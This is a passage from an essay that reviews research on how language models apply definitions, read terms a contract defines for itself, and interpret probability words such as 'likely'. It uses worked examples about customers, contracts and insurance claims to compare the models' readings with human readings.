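A program that rejected every definition would score 100 percent on the altered ones and 0 on the correct ones, for an average of 50. The average in the last column is therefore a fairer summary than the high rejection rates, and by that measure none of the models was good at telling correct definitions from altered ones. The models differed mostly in how readily they accepted definitions. In the explanations the researchers sampled, five of the models usually rejected correct definitions for faults the definitions did not have. GPT-5.2 with reasoning more often made an accurate criticism but applied too strict a standard.

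The low acceptance rates may be partly due to the prompt. As printed, it contains the question "Is this technical definition correct?" and a place for the definition, but no place for the term. If the models didn't see the term, they had to guess what was being defined to judge whether the definition was correct. The study also has no human comparison, and Ejaz and colleagues concede that some of the alterations would be hard for people to spot.

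All six models found deleted phrases harder to detect than swapped words, and Opus 4.6 caught only 48 percent of the deletions. For example, the standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare parts that stay idle until a *primary* part fails, but the altered version said only "until a failure occurs". GPT-5.2 accepted the altered version, yet its explanation described the primary part failing. It had supplied the missing detail without reporting the omission, much as Koch's charitable listener would. A user who leaves "in the last 30 days" out of a definition of "active" could get the same kind of approval.

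### Good definitions with senses missing

Models are better at writing definitions than at judging them. In *Word Definitions from Large Language Models*, Pham, Wong and colleagues (2025) compared definitions of 2,512 English words by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those in three dictionaries. They used a program to measure how much the definitions differed in meaning, then read the fifty pairs in which GPT-4 and Merriam-Webster differed most. GPT-4 didn't define two of the words. They judged that 47 of its other 48 definitions matched the dictionary's. The exception was "Acton", which GPT-4 defined as a place and Merriam-Webster as a person. Since these were the most doubtful cases, most of the remaining definitions were probably sound.

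The models had not simply copied the dictionaries, since Merriam-Webster and Dictionary.com shared about twice as many long phrases with each other as either did with any model. But Pham and colleagues only compared definitions and never asked the models to apply the words. We would expect this result if models can easily produce correct definitions, which is also why users can infer little from a correct definition about how a model will apply the word.

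A definition can also be correct but leave out the sense the user needs. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models to define nouns with several distinct meanings, such as "bat". They asked for a definition, a definition "in simple language", or an explanation suited to a five-year-old. They counted a reply as complete if it gave every meaning, mentioned that there were others, or asked which the user had in mind.

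Depending on the model, 69 to 84 percent of the ordinary definitions were complete, compared with 22 to 44 percent of those in simple language and 1 to 16 percent of those for a five-year-old. GPT-4o mini's ordinary definition of "bat" included both the animal and the sports equipment, but its simplified definition mentioned only the animal. The simplified definition is a problem because it doesn't indicate that the word has another meaning. Leaving out that meaning is not an error in itself, and a child may be better off with one meaning at a time.

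The models could often supply the missing senses. When the prompt included a reminder that some words have more than one meaning, Llama 4 Maverick's share of complete explanations for a five-year-old rose from about 3 percent to 54 percent, but GPT-4o mini's score on ordinary definitions fell by 17 points. Ellinger and colleagues did not check whether the definitions were accurate. GPT-4o mini also did most of the scoring, but its scores agreed with a researcher's on 86 to 93 percent of a sample, and the differences between the prompts were far larger than the rate of disagreement.

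### Asking for cases

Suppose the user with ten customers asks the assistant what it means by "active", and it replies "bought something in the last 30 days". That is his own definition, so he is reassured. If the assistant then counts logins anyway, he is worse off for having asked, because he now has a reason to trust the number. Asking which customers are active is a stronger check, because the assistant has to apply the word to answer. If its list includes customer 4, who has bought nothing this month, the user can see the mismatch whatever definition the assistant gave.

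Only customers 4 to 7 can reveal a difference. A user who doesn't know the assistant's rule can still pick people he would hesitate over, such as someone who logs in every day but never buys. He would also learn whether he has a rule himself. A later section covers putting the same cases to both sides.

Even a correct definition and a few correct classifications are weak evidence that a model will apply a concept reliably. In a simulation with the models that did better than chance, Mancoridis and colleagues calculated how often a model would get all of the next ten questions about a concept's use right. The figure was 0.19 after a correct definition alone and 0.40 after a correct definition and four correct classifications, so a model that passed all four still made at least one mistake in the next ten more often than not. If every question were equally hard and independent of the others,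 those figures would correspond to getting about 85 and 91 percent of individual questions right.

A model may also contradict itself by classifying a case one way when asked and another way during the task. For the vouchers, the user can avoid this problem by asking for the list of recipients before the assistant sends anything. If the list has seven names and he expected three, he will see a disagreement that a definition might not have revealed.

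## Familiar words that a document defines in its own way

The companies in *Frigaliment* went to court partly because their contracts did not define "chicken". Lawyers try to prevent such disputes by defining important words in one place and capitalising them from then on. This works for people who have read the definitions, but a reader who sees only a later clause, as a language model often does, may assume that a familiar word has its usual meaning.

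Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, give the example of an agreement between a manufacturer and a distributor. The agreement restricts "Trademarks" to the trademarks and trade names listed in its Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to notify the manufacturer of any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under this definition, if a third company starts using a name that isn't in Exhibit A but that customers could confuse with the manufacturer's, the distributor doesn't have to report it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra answered wrongly on whether the distributor must report the name when given the reporting clause without the definition, and correctly when given both.

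The reporting clause contains no sign that "Trademarks" has a narrow meaning. Its writer could leave out the definition because the two companies already shared it, but a model that sees only the clause doesn't have it.

A lawyer who knows that Exhibit A lists the Trademarks and an assistant working without that list could agree that the distributor must report misuse of the Trademarks. Their different readings of "Trademarks" would do no harm until an unlisted name came up. They could do more harm in a clause that lets the distributor *use* the Trademarks, because a distributor who trusted the wider reading might print an unlisted name on its vans without permission.

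Even the reporting question is open to dispute. Trademark law often treats a confusingly similar name as an infringement of the registered one, so a lawyer could argue that the third company is misusing a listed name, although Wu and Xiao count only the listed names.

Models often receive a clause without its definition because many systems search a contract for the passages most relevant to a question and give the model only those. When Wu and Xiao tried this on commercial contracts, only 29 to 44 percent of searches returned the relevant definition. A user who pastes in the whole contract avoids this particular problem.

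### Using a definition and noticing that one is missing

To handle such words, a model has to apply a definition when it has one and recognise when it lacks one. Wu and Xiao tested the first ability with 1,244 questions that people had written for Inverse Scaling, a 2023 project that looked for tasks on which larger models do worse. Each question redefines a word and then asks something that depends on the new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8 percent of the questions, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0 percent. When Wu and Xiao deleted the new meaning, both GPT models used the usual one about 98 percent of the time.

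So the OpenAI models rarely ignore a definition they are given. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ignored the definition on more than a third of the questions, and anyone relying on it would have to check its answers even after supplying every definition.

Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then tested language models on the terms without showing them the definitions. Some terms were common words with a new meaning, some were made-up words, and some were ordinary words in their usual meaning. The questions were multiple choice with four options.

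| Kind of word | Questions | GPT-6-astra wrong | DeepSeek V4 Flash wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 156 | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 158 | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Ordinary word in its usual meaning | 142 | 4.2% | 14.8% |

Both models did much worse on the familiar words than on the invented ones, which no model could have met before. Wu and Xiao suggest that the models fall back on the meaning they already know, which seems to fit. They have no such meaning for an invented word, so they have to work one out from the surrounding text, which often contains enough clues.

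The comparison doesn't prove this explanation, because the questions about redefined words may also have been harder in other ways. A wrong answer also doesn't always show a failure of understanding. If a passage contains no clue to the special meaning, a person would probably get the question wrong too, though no people took the test. A sensible person might reply that the answer depends on how the company uses the word, but the models had to choose one of four options. The error rates therefore measure the effect of a missing definition only when a model has to answer. A later section discusses how often an assistant would answer if it could ask instead.

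### Why the errors give no warning

A model can give the same wrong answer to such a question repeatedly, so a user can't rely on varying answers to show when to look up a definition. DeepSeek V4 Flash first answered 761 questions about the invented vocabularies with the setting that picks its most probable answer, and got 229 wrong. It then answered each question ten more times with a setting that lets its answers vary. On 93 of the 229, or 41 percent, it gave the same wrong answer all ten times.

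Taking the most common of the ten answers corrected only 38 percent of the original errors. It worked worst for redefined common words, correcting 35 percent of the errors, compared with 57 percent for words used in their usual meaning.

The exact figures are doubtful because on 61 of the 229 questions, all ten later answers were the same *correct* one. If the first answer was the most probable, any other answer had a probability of at most one half, and the chance of getting it ten times in a row was below one in a thousand. That should not happen 61 times, so the two runs probably differed in some way besides the setting. Even so, 93 questions got the same wrong answer ten times, and a user who asked one of them again would have felt reassured.

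The other obvious signal is the model's stated confidence. Wu and Xiao measure how well such signals identify errors using AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, with doubt scores of 30 and 10, and three correct ones, with scores of 20, 5 and 5. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect signal scores 1, and a signal unrelated to errors scores about 0.5.

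On 456 of the questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence and the disagreement among its ten answers each had an AUROC of 0.62. For redefined common words, confidence scored 0.46 and disagreement 0.56. With so few questions, 0.46 can't be distinguished from chance, though a score reliably below 0.5 would mean that the model was more confident when it was wrong. Confidence did better on invented words, at 0.72. Apparently the model can partly detect that it doesn't know an invented word, but not that a familiar word has an unfamiliar meaning.

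Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports its confidence with each answer, gave much more useful confidence scores when it had a definition. On contract questions, their AUROC was 0.64 without definitions and 0.87 when Jev also had a short explanation of the term. The explanation changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two results concern different errors. Still, they are consistent with the idea that a model can notice difficulty with the information it has more easily than it can notice missing information. Wu and Xiao tested confidence and repeated answers only on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Jev, so GPT-6-astra might give better warnings.

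Asking a second model is also a weak check, because it may make the same mistake, such as reading "Trademarks" in the usual way. Of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, DeepSeek V4 Flash also got 78 percent wrong. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been 29 percent.

### Where the definition has to come from

Supplying the original definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on the 761 questions from 70 to 97 percent. It corrected 209 answers and made only 6 correct answers wrong. Wu and Xiao also had the model write its own explanation of each term, given the term's field but not the company's definition. Accuracy with these explanations was 71 percent, because they corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct answers wrong.

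Telling an assistant to define its terms before answering may therefore not help, because the assistant will probably write down the usual meaning, the same one it wrongly assumed. A reader who knows the document's own definition could still compare the two and notice the mistake.

Part of the improvement might have come from a shortcut, since a definition can share words with the correct option. Given a short explanation based on the definition, a rule that only matched words could answer about 69 percent of the 456 questions correctly. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions where word-matching gave no clue to the answer. Accuracy on these still rose from 62 to 91 percent with the original definition, but fell to 54 percent with the model's own explanation.

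Errors on real contracts were harder to correct. On 1,500 questions, the contracts' definitions raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 79 to 84 percent. They corrected 163 of its 320 errors, about half, but also made 83 correct answers wrong. Some definitions refer to other parts of a contract, and in one case the answer depended on a redacted exhibit.

The half that remained is weak evidence that models can't apply contract definitions. Wu and Xiao also wrote 671 separate questions directly around the definitions, and the original wording raised accuracy on these from 77 to 98 percent. The results probably differ because many of the 1,500 questions depended on something besides the definition or had no clear answer.

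A model wrote most of the questions and their answer keys, and some keys have weak support. Two other models checked 20 questions of each kind against the sources. Both supported the key on 18 of the questions about invented vocabularies but on only 13 of the contract questions. Wu and Xiao had also written questions about the jargon of Reddit communities and of a cryptocurrency exchange. Both models supported only 3 of the 20 Reddit keys and 5 of the 20 exchange keys. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 questions, most of which the checking models had disagreed about, and judged 14 of them invalid or unsupported by the source. That sample deliberately included doubtful cases, so it doesn't show how many keys are bad overall. Some of GPT-5.6-terra's "errors" on contracts were probably reasonable answers to faulty questions, and the results for the invented vocabularies are more trustworthy.

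The contract questions also make the problem look more common than it is. Wu and Xiao wrote them to test the boundaries of definitions, then ranked 6,529 of them by difficulty using a small model that had the answer key. The question about Trademarks ranked as harder than 99.7 percent of the others. Without definitions, GPT-5.6-terra got 1 percent wrong in the easiest of five groups and 52 percent in the hardest. Its overall error rate, weighted by group size, was 13.2 percent.

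On two existing contract tests, definitions made hardly any difference. They changed a model's score for finding clauses by at most 0.3 points out of 100, and its accuracy in judging whether a statement follows from a contract by 1.1 points. Most questions people ask about contracts may not depend on the exact limits of a term's definition, though Wu and Xiao have no data on real requests.

The simplest remedy is to supply definitions routinely, since neither the user nor the model can easily identify which questions depend on a document's own definitions. In another of Wu and Xiao's experiments, a search program passed eight passages from each contract to the model. Accuracy rose from 82 to 88 percent when the model also received the definitions of all the defined terms that the program detected.

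### Guessing what is missing from the rest of the contract

A model that has most of a contract might be able to infer the rest. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested this by hiding a negotiated clause in a real contract. They described a dispute that the clause would settle and asked people and models to choose the outcome from four options.

In a dispute over one contract, a rapper slipped and fell shortly before a concert and had to cancel, and the question was whether the booking agency could still claim its commission. Under the hidden clause, it could, unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. Only 32 percent of ordinary respondents chose the right outcome, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. The leading models were right more than 90 percent of the time. Across three such disputes, ordinary respondents averaged 55 percent correct,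 lawyers 59 percent and models 88 percent. The models also did well on more than a hundred other contracts.

This is the best evidence that a missing piece of a contract does not always mislead a model, although the rest of the rapper's contract contained a strong hint, a sentence saying that cancellation does not affect the agency's right to commission. The models were almost always right when the hidden clause was normal for that kind of deal, but only about 60 percent of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one third from the wording of the particular contract.

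A local definition that departs from the usual meaning is unusual in this way. A model would read "Trademarks" broadly based on general expectations, and only the contract itself could correct that reading. The models still scored well above chance on unusual clauses, so the other clauses in a contract help, but a user couldn't safely rely on them in place of the definition.

The visible text sometimes misled the models. In a dispute between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company, the hidden clause let the manufacturer charge for unwanted bottles at either the current price or the cost of materials and storage. In 84 runs, models correctly answered whether the tea company had to pay, but they never went on to identify the correct price. In 81 of those runs, they chose the price printed elsewhere in the contract. People did much better on the question about price.

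### When a later sentence undoes a definition

A model may not use a word as defined even when it has seen the definition. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told a model to interpret one word as if it were another, such as "letter" as if it were "mouse". They then gave it an unfinished sentence, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray", and recorded the probability of each word coming next. They did this for all 870 ordered pairs of 30 common words.

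The model learned from the instruction to write a substitute word, such as "letter", where it would otherwise have written the natural one, such as "mouse". The substitute's average probability rose from almost zero to 59 percent, and the natural word's fell from 18 percent to 2 percent.

In the main experiment, Goworek and Dubossarsky put one more sentence between the instruction and the unfinished sentence. They did not tell the model that the extra sentence had anything to do with the new meaning. Its effect depended on how its use of the words related to the instruction:

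| Instruction | Later sentence | Effect on the instructed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Reversed |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | Reversed |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | Weakened but not reversed |

The extra sentence had little effect when there was no instruction. After an instruction, a single extra sentence could make the model prefer the original word again, as if the sentence were evidence that the new meaning no longer applied. Four other wordings of the instruction, tested on 56 pairs, produced a similar pattern.

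In both reversals, the word that became more probable had just appeared in the extra sentence, and models tend to repeat recent words in their input. Repetition can't explain every result, because "mouse" appears in the extra sentence in the last row but becomes less probable. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that their experiment can't determine what happens inside the model. The experiment also measured which word the model would write, which may differ from how it would interpret the word when reading.

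The most likely accident in a contract is that someone defines "Trademarks" narrowly and then uses it loosely in a later clause. This matches the last row, where the redefined word appears in its ordinary sense and the instruction loses force but is not reversed. The two reversals have less in common with normal contracts, because they depend on the *other* word appearing in a revealing place.

The experiment used only Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is far weaker than current assistants. The model had to produce the next word without first working through the conflict. GPT-6-astra's near-perfect score on stated redefinitions suggests that newer models follow a definition more reliably, but that test had no later sentence that conflicted with the definition. The result is therefore weak evidence about how current models would handle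 long documents that use their defined terms inconsistently, but it is a reason to test them on such documents.

### Asking a model for the ordinary meaning

When a contract or law doesn't define a word, American judges often ask what ordinary speakers would understand by it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a 2024 appeal, the question was whether a contractor's insurance for his landscaping work covered an injury on a trampoline he had set into a family's back yard. One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". He argued that models might be good at such questions because they learn from a "mind-bogglingly enormous" amount of everyday writing.

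*Speaking of Language* (2026), a survey of research on language about language, objects that this confuses picking up how people use a word with being able to describe that use when asked. The objection is plausible, given how often models define a concept correctly and then misapply it. But it doesn't show that a model's description of ordinary meaning will be wrong, since showing that would require a comparison with people.

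*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 138 short stories about insurance claims, based on real policies. More than 1,300 people had already said whether each claim was covered. The researchers gave 15 models the same claims in nine wordings that should all lead to the same decision. Some wordings asked whether the customer was covered, some whether the customer was *not* covered, and some whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

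Across the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 claims, the model reached the same decision under all nine wordings in only 9. Three models gave the same answer to every claim when asked in the plainest wording. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, was more stable, and at least eight of its nine decisions agreed on 68 of the 138 claims. Purushothama and colleagues warn that someone with an interest in the outcome could try different wordings until the model gave the answer they wanted.

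The nine wordings make the models look somewhat worse than they would in normal use. One was a question about whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered, which is hard for people too. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were consistent on only a third of the items.

Even with the best wording, GPT-4's answers accounted for only 60 percent of the variation in how many people thought a claim was covered. When the researchers used the human answers to choose the most favourable cut-off between "covered" and "not covered", GPT-4 matched the majority on 83 percent of the claims. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority on 61 percent.

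In one insurance claim, the policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. A sculptor had filled her bath with paint, the bath cracked, and the paint ruined her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17 percent of people did. The prompt may partly explain the difference, because Purushothama and colleagues had added an opening phrase asking the model to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source". GPT-4 may have answered whether the bath was inside the house, which it was, while people noticed that paint isn't water.

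Purushothama and colleagues think judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is right 83 percent of the time, because it is still wrong in about one case in six. They also report a study by Eric Martínez, which used words from decided court cases and found a similar rate for GPT-4. Martínez drew a more favourable conclusion, because GPT-4 tracked ordinary people's views at least as well as the court did. A judge who distrusts the model has to rely on something else, such as their own intuition, which may be no closer to what most people think.

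All these results concern models that developers have since replaced. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up in which GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering, gave fairly stable answers across wordings but still often differed from people. More reasoning may even hurt in some legal tasks. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* reports that GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, classified clauses in employment contracts better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the reasoning models read too much into ambiguous terms. Newer models therefore seem to have improved more at answering consistently across wordings than at matching ordinary readers.

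The most recent comparison with people is more encouraging, though it concerns "reasonable", a word that lawyers deliberately leave vague. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) asked 500 people and 26 models for numbers in 25 situations where the law might require someone to act reasonably, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, or how many weeks late a building project could be. About half the people gave a reasonable number and the rest gave an ideal one. Each model answered each question twenty times, giving only a number.

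The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but varied much less. The models sometimes treated "reasonable" as if it were a fixed rule. Their answers also tended to favour companies and the government, and were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues regard the findings about bias as preliminary. A tenant who asks an assistant what counts as reasonable notice may get a sensible number without learning that the landlord could have a different, equally sensible one in mind.

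## What a chatbot means by "likely" and what people hear

A user and an assistant can also attach different numbers to the word "likely". Suppose the user with ten customers asks whether customer 2 will order again this month, and the assistant says it is likely. The user may take this to mean a 65 percent chance, when the assistant would have said 80 percent if asked for a number. A gap of that size appeared in tests of GPT-4, but it seems to be smaller in newer models.

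### Current models

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions of probability, ten times each. They compared the answers with human averages that Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz had pooled in 1990 from 20 studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and matched the human averages almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models gave most of the other expressions somewhat higher numbers than people did.

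The size of the difference can be worked out from pairs of opposites. If "likely" means 80 and "unlikely" means 20, the two add up to 100. People's averages add up to less, and the models' come closer:

| Pair | People's total | Models' total | Average difference per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| likely, unlikely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 points |
| probable, improbable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 points |
| very likely, very unlikely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 points |

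The gap was widest for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. But few people in the human studies answered near 37. Some put "possible" near zero and others near 50, so a model that answers 51 agrees well only with the second group.

Small models such as Llama 3 8B deviated most, so the gaps for the strongest models are probably smaller than these averages. The human figures are also more than 35 years old, and people may use the words differently now.

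### Reading the word and writing it

These numbers measure how a model interprets a word that someone else supplies. They may not predict when the model would choose that word itself, which is what the user needs to know, because models can define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

Petridis and colleagues tested whether models interpret words the same way they use them. They picked a number at random, asked a model for a word that fits it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word represents. A model that always answered 50 would miss the original number by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 missed by 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15. Four models, including GPT-5.4 nano, missed by more than 25.

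*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested word choice more directly. It gave nine models lists of 100 probability estimates for events such as floods and cancer, and asked them to choose the best of seven phrases for each list, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same list, and its choices were within 8 points of expert scales on average. Seven other models, most of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points. The wrong phrases tended to be too strong.

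That complicates a warning from Petridis and colleagues. They reason that readers will underestimate the probability a model is expressing, because models assign higher numbers to these words than people do. This follows only if the model uses "likely" for the same probabilities it assigns to the word. The models that chose overly strong phrases would lead readers to overestimate the probability instead. Both errors are small for the strongest models, but asking a weak model what "likely" means doesn't tell the user whether to adjust its estimate up or down.

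The models were much worse at describing how certain a forecast itself was. Even GPT-5.4 mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". In the test, the typical spread around a 50 percent forecast ranged from about 7 points to less than 2, and there is no common convention for which of these spreads counts as "highly certain". A middling phrase is therefore not clearly wrong, but a reader learns little from it if the model uses it for both the widest and the narrowest spreads.

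### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

The claim that chatbots and people mean different things by "likely" became widely known through a newspaper-style article by one of the researchers, *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026). Its headline says of chatbots, "They mean 80% when they say 'likely' but humans hear 65%", but the article gives the two figures only as an example of what might happen.

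The evidence comes from *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), a preprint later published in *npj Complexity*. The study took its human estimates for 17 expressions from an earlier survey of 123 people. The models were given 15 short sentences for each expression, such as "They will probably launch before us", and gave a probability for the event each sentence described.

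GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's on 12 of the 17 expressions, and GPT-3.5's on 11. GPT-4's median answer matched the human one for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". It was 10 points away for "probable", "unlikely", "little chance" and "we doubt", and 15 points away for "likely".

The preprint reports the headline's 15-point gap for GPT-4. It plots the two medians without printing their values, so its text doesn't confirm the figures of 80 and 65. The 65 is plausible for people, since *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pooled several older human studies and got 65.5 for "likely". The headline overstates the finding by describing what chatbots mean when they "say" the word, because the experiment measured how GPT-4 interpreted the word when reading it.

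Kejriwal's article also reports that changing "he" to "she" in a prompt often made the estimates more rigid, but the preprint found almost no difference. The one exception it reports is GPT-4's "probably", where the medians were identical and the p-value was 0.07, above the usual cutoff for significance of 0.05. The models' answers to these prompts varied less than people's, but this was true for both "he" and "she". The gendered sentences were also all about habits, such as taking the bus to work, so the narrow range may have little to do with gender.

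Language made a larger difference. Asking in Chinese moved the median for "highly likely" by 10 points in both GPT models, and the median for "we doubt" by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. The shift for "we doubt" may be a translation problem. The common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect", and someone who suspects something is true thinks it fairly probable.

### Why other studies found agreement

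A year earlier, *Use of Probabilistic Phrases in a Coordination Game* (Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues, 2023) had reached a more favourable conclusion about GPT-4. In the game, one player turns a probability into a phrase and the other tries to recover the number. The study tested only the second player's part, using 23 phrases in medical or investment advice, with 25 people in each setting. For each person, the researchers calculated the total distance between that person's answers and everyone else's. GPT-4's total was below the median in both settings, so it agreed with the group better than a typical member did.

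The two verdicts are compatible. Suppose five people take "likely" to mean 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85 percent, and a model always takes it to mean 80. The model is 15 points above the human median of 65. But its average distance from the five people is 17 points, and if we calculate each person's average distance from the other four, the median is 17.5. So the model fails when compared with the middle of the group but passes when compared with its members. People disagree so much about these words, as they do about ordinary nouns, that it is easy for a model to be as close to people as they are to one another.

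Maloney and colleagues also found regular differences. GPT-4's numbers were more spread out than people's, and they were far from the human median for "low risk" in the investment setting and "not certain" in the medical one.

The wording of the question probably also matters. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gave 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked how probable *Maria* thought it was. Tang and colleagues had asked the model what *it* thought, which invites it to add its own opinion. The people in Tang and colleagues' survey had also never seen the sentences the models read, whereas Belem and colleagues gave people and models the same kind of material.

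Under these conditions, GPT-4's average answers were within 4.6 points of the human averages, compared with 8.9 for a typical individual. Seven of the ten models matched the group's answers significantly better than individuals did.

The models did worse when the sentence concerned a fact they could judge. On average, six of the better models gave the same expression a number 7 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true, a much larger difference than people showed. In an example from Belem and colleagues, two passages each report that scientists found something "probable". ChatGPT's headline for the passage on human-caused climate change said that scientists "conclude" it. Its headline for the passage linking early vaccination to autism said that the study "suggests" a "possible link". Many readers would welcome the second headline's caution, but it would mislead them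 about what the passage said.

### When the gap changes a decision

The assistant tells the user that an order from customer 2 is likely. The user has to decide whether to buy stock before he knows if the order will come. If he buys the stock, he makes £300 if the order comes and loses £700 if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of an order, he breaks even when 300*p* = 700(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.7, and he should buy the stock only if the chance is above 70 percent.

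| Assistant's number | What the user hears | What he does | Average result, if the assistant's number is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | Doesn't buy the stock | Misses a gain of £100 |
| 65% | 80% | Buys the stock | Loses £50 |

Both rows are false agreements if either party would not call the other's number "likely".

The gap matters here because the 70 percent chance the user needs lies between the two readings of "likely", 65 and 80 percent. A user who needed a 50 percent chance would buy the stock on either reading, and one who needed 90 percent would not buy it on either. If users' thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a 15-point gap would change about 15 decisions in 100, and the 5-point gap typical of newer models would change about 5. The gap for "possible" is still 14 points, which would change about 14.

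Even if a user and an assistant understand "likely" in the same way, the word may not be precise enough to answer the user's question, because it covers a range of probabilities. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that various AI-written answers expressed. The ranges averaged 23 points in English and 29 in Hindi. A reader who takes "likely" to mean anything from 60 to 83 percent can't tell from the word whether the chance is above 70 percent.

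The ranges also differed by language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher numbers to the least confident phrases, and Japanese speakers gave lower numbers to the most confident ones. Each language had only seven to ten raters, and Terranova and colleagues excluded people whose answers to very strong or very weak phrases looked careless. Some of those people may have just understood the phrases in an unusual way, so the real variation could be wider.

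### What a stated number settles

If the assistant says "80 percent", the user can compare that with 70 percent and buy the stock. He no longer has to guess what "likely" means, but he still needs to know whether the 80 percent is accurate. A model is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the things it rates at 80 percent turn out to be true. If only 60 percent do, buying the stock loses £100 on average, and the user would have been better off hearing "likely", taking it to mean 65 percent and not buying.

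The percentages that models state are often poorly calibrated. Terranova and colleagues tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and found that stated percentages were the worst calibrated of four measures of confidence. The models' verbal hedges were better calibrated once the researchers converted them into numbers using native speakers' ratings. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), which covered 80 models, also found that words were better calibrated than numbers.

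*ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 of the strongest models on 200 questions. Two did better than the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its confidence accordingly. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so users can't assume that the model with the best answers also gives the most reliable percentages.

Another approach is to measure how often a model is right when it uses the word "likely", instead of asking it what the word means. Duan and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on science questions. Their fitted value for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people, and their value for "likely" was 0. Read as a probability, that 0 would mean GPT-4o was wrong every time it wrote "likely". But the published GPT-4o values look more like a ranking or a rescaled score than probabilities, because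 they are all multiples of 1/31 and run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. The result is some evidence that ranking GPT-4o's hedges by accuracy gives a different order from the one people would expect, but the individual numbers are not safe to use.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75 percent of models' wrong answers contained no hedge for a user to interpret. Unhedged answers were wrong less often than hedged ones, 40 percent of the time compared with 64 percent, but a user who took a plain statement as a sign of confidence would still often have been misled.

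A percentage also doesn't define the event. If the assistant gives an 80 percent chance that customer 2 will still be active next month, it is forecasting a login, but the user will plan for a purchase. Customer 2 meets both definitions of "active" today, so the user can't tell from the forecast that the assistant is using a different one.

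## What people mean by "enthusiastic" and what a model writes

Suppose the user with ten customers asks the assistant to write them an enthusiastic email about a new product. He finds the email enthusiastic and sends it. A week later, a customer asks about the "record early sales" it mentioned, and the user realises there were none. If the word had been "likely", he could have asked the assistant what probability it meant. But "enthusiastic" was an instruction, and he could see how the assistant had interpreted it only from what it wrote.

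Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, looked for words that change a model's output in ways users don't expect. They use the term "operational semantics" for how a model changes its output when someone adds a given word to its instructions. Their lists of style words gave 27,084 pairs to check (for example, whether "enthusiastic" text is also "dishonest"). Reading outputs one by one would have been slow, so they devised a way to find the suspicious pairs first.

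### Comparing words by their effects

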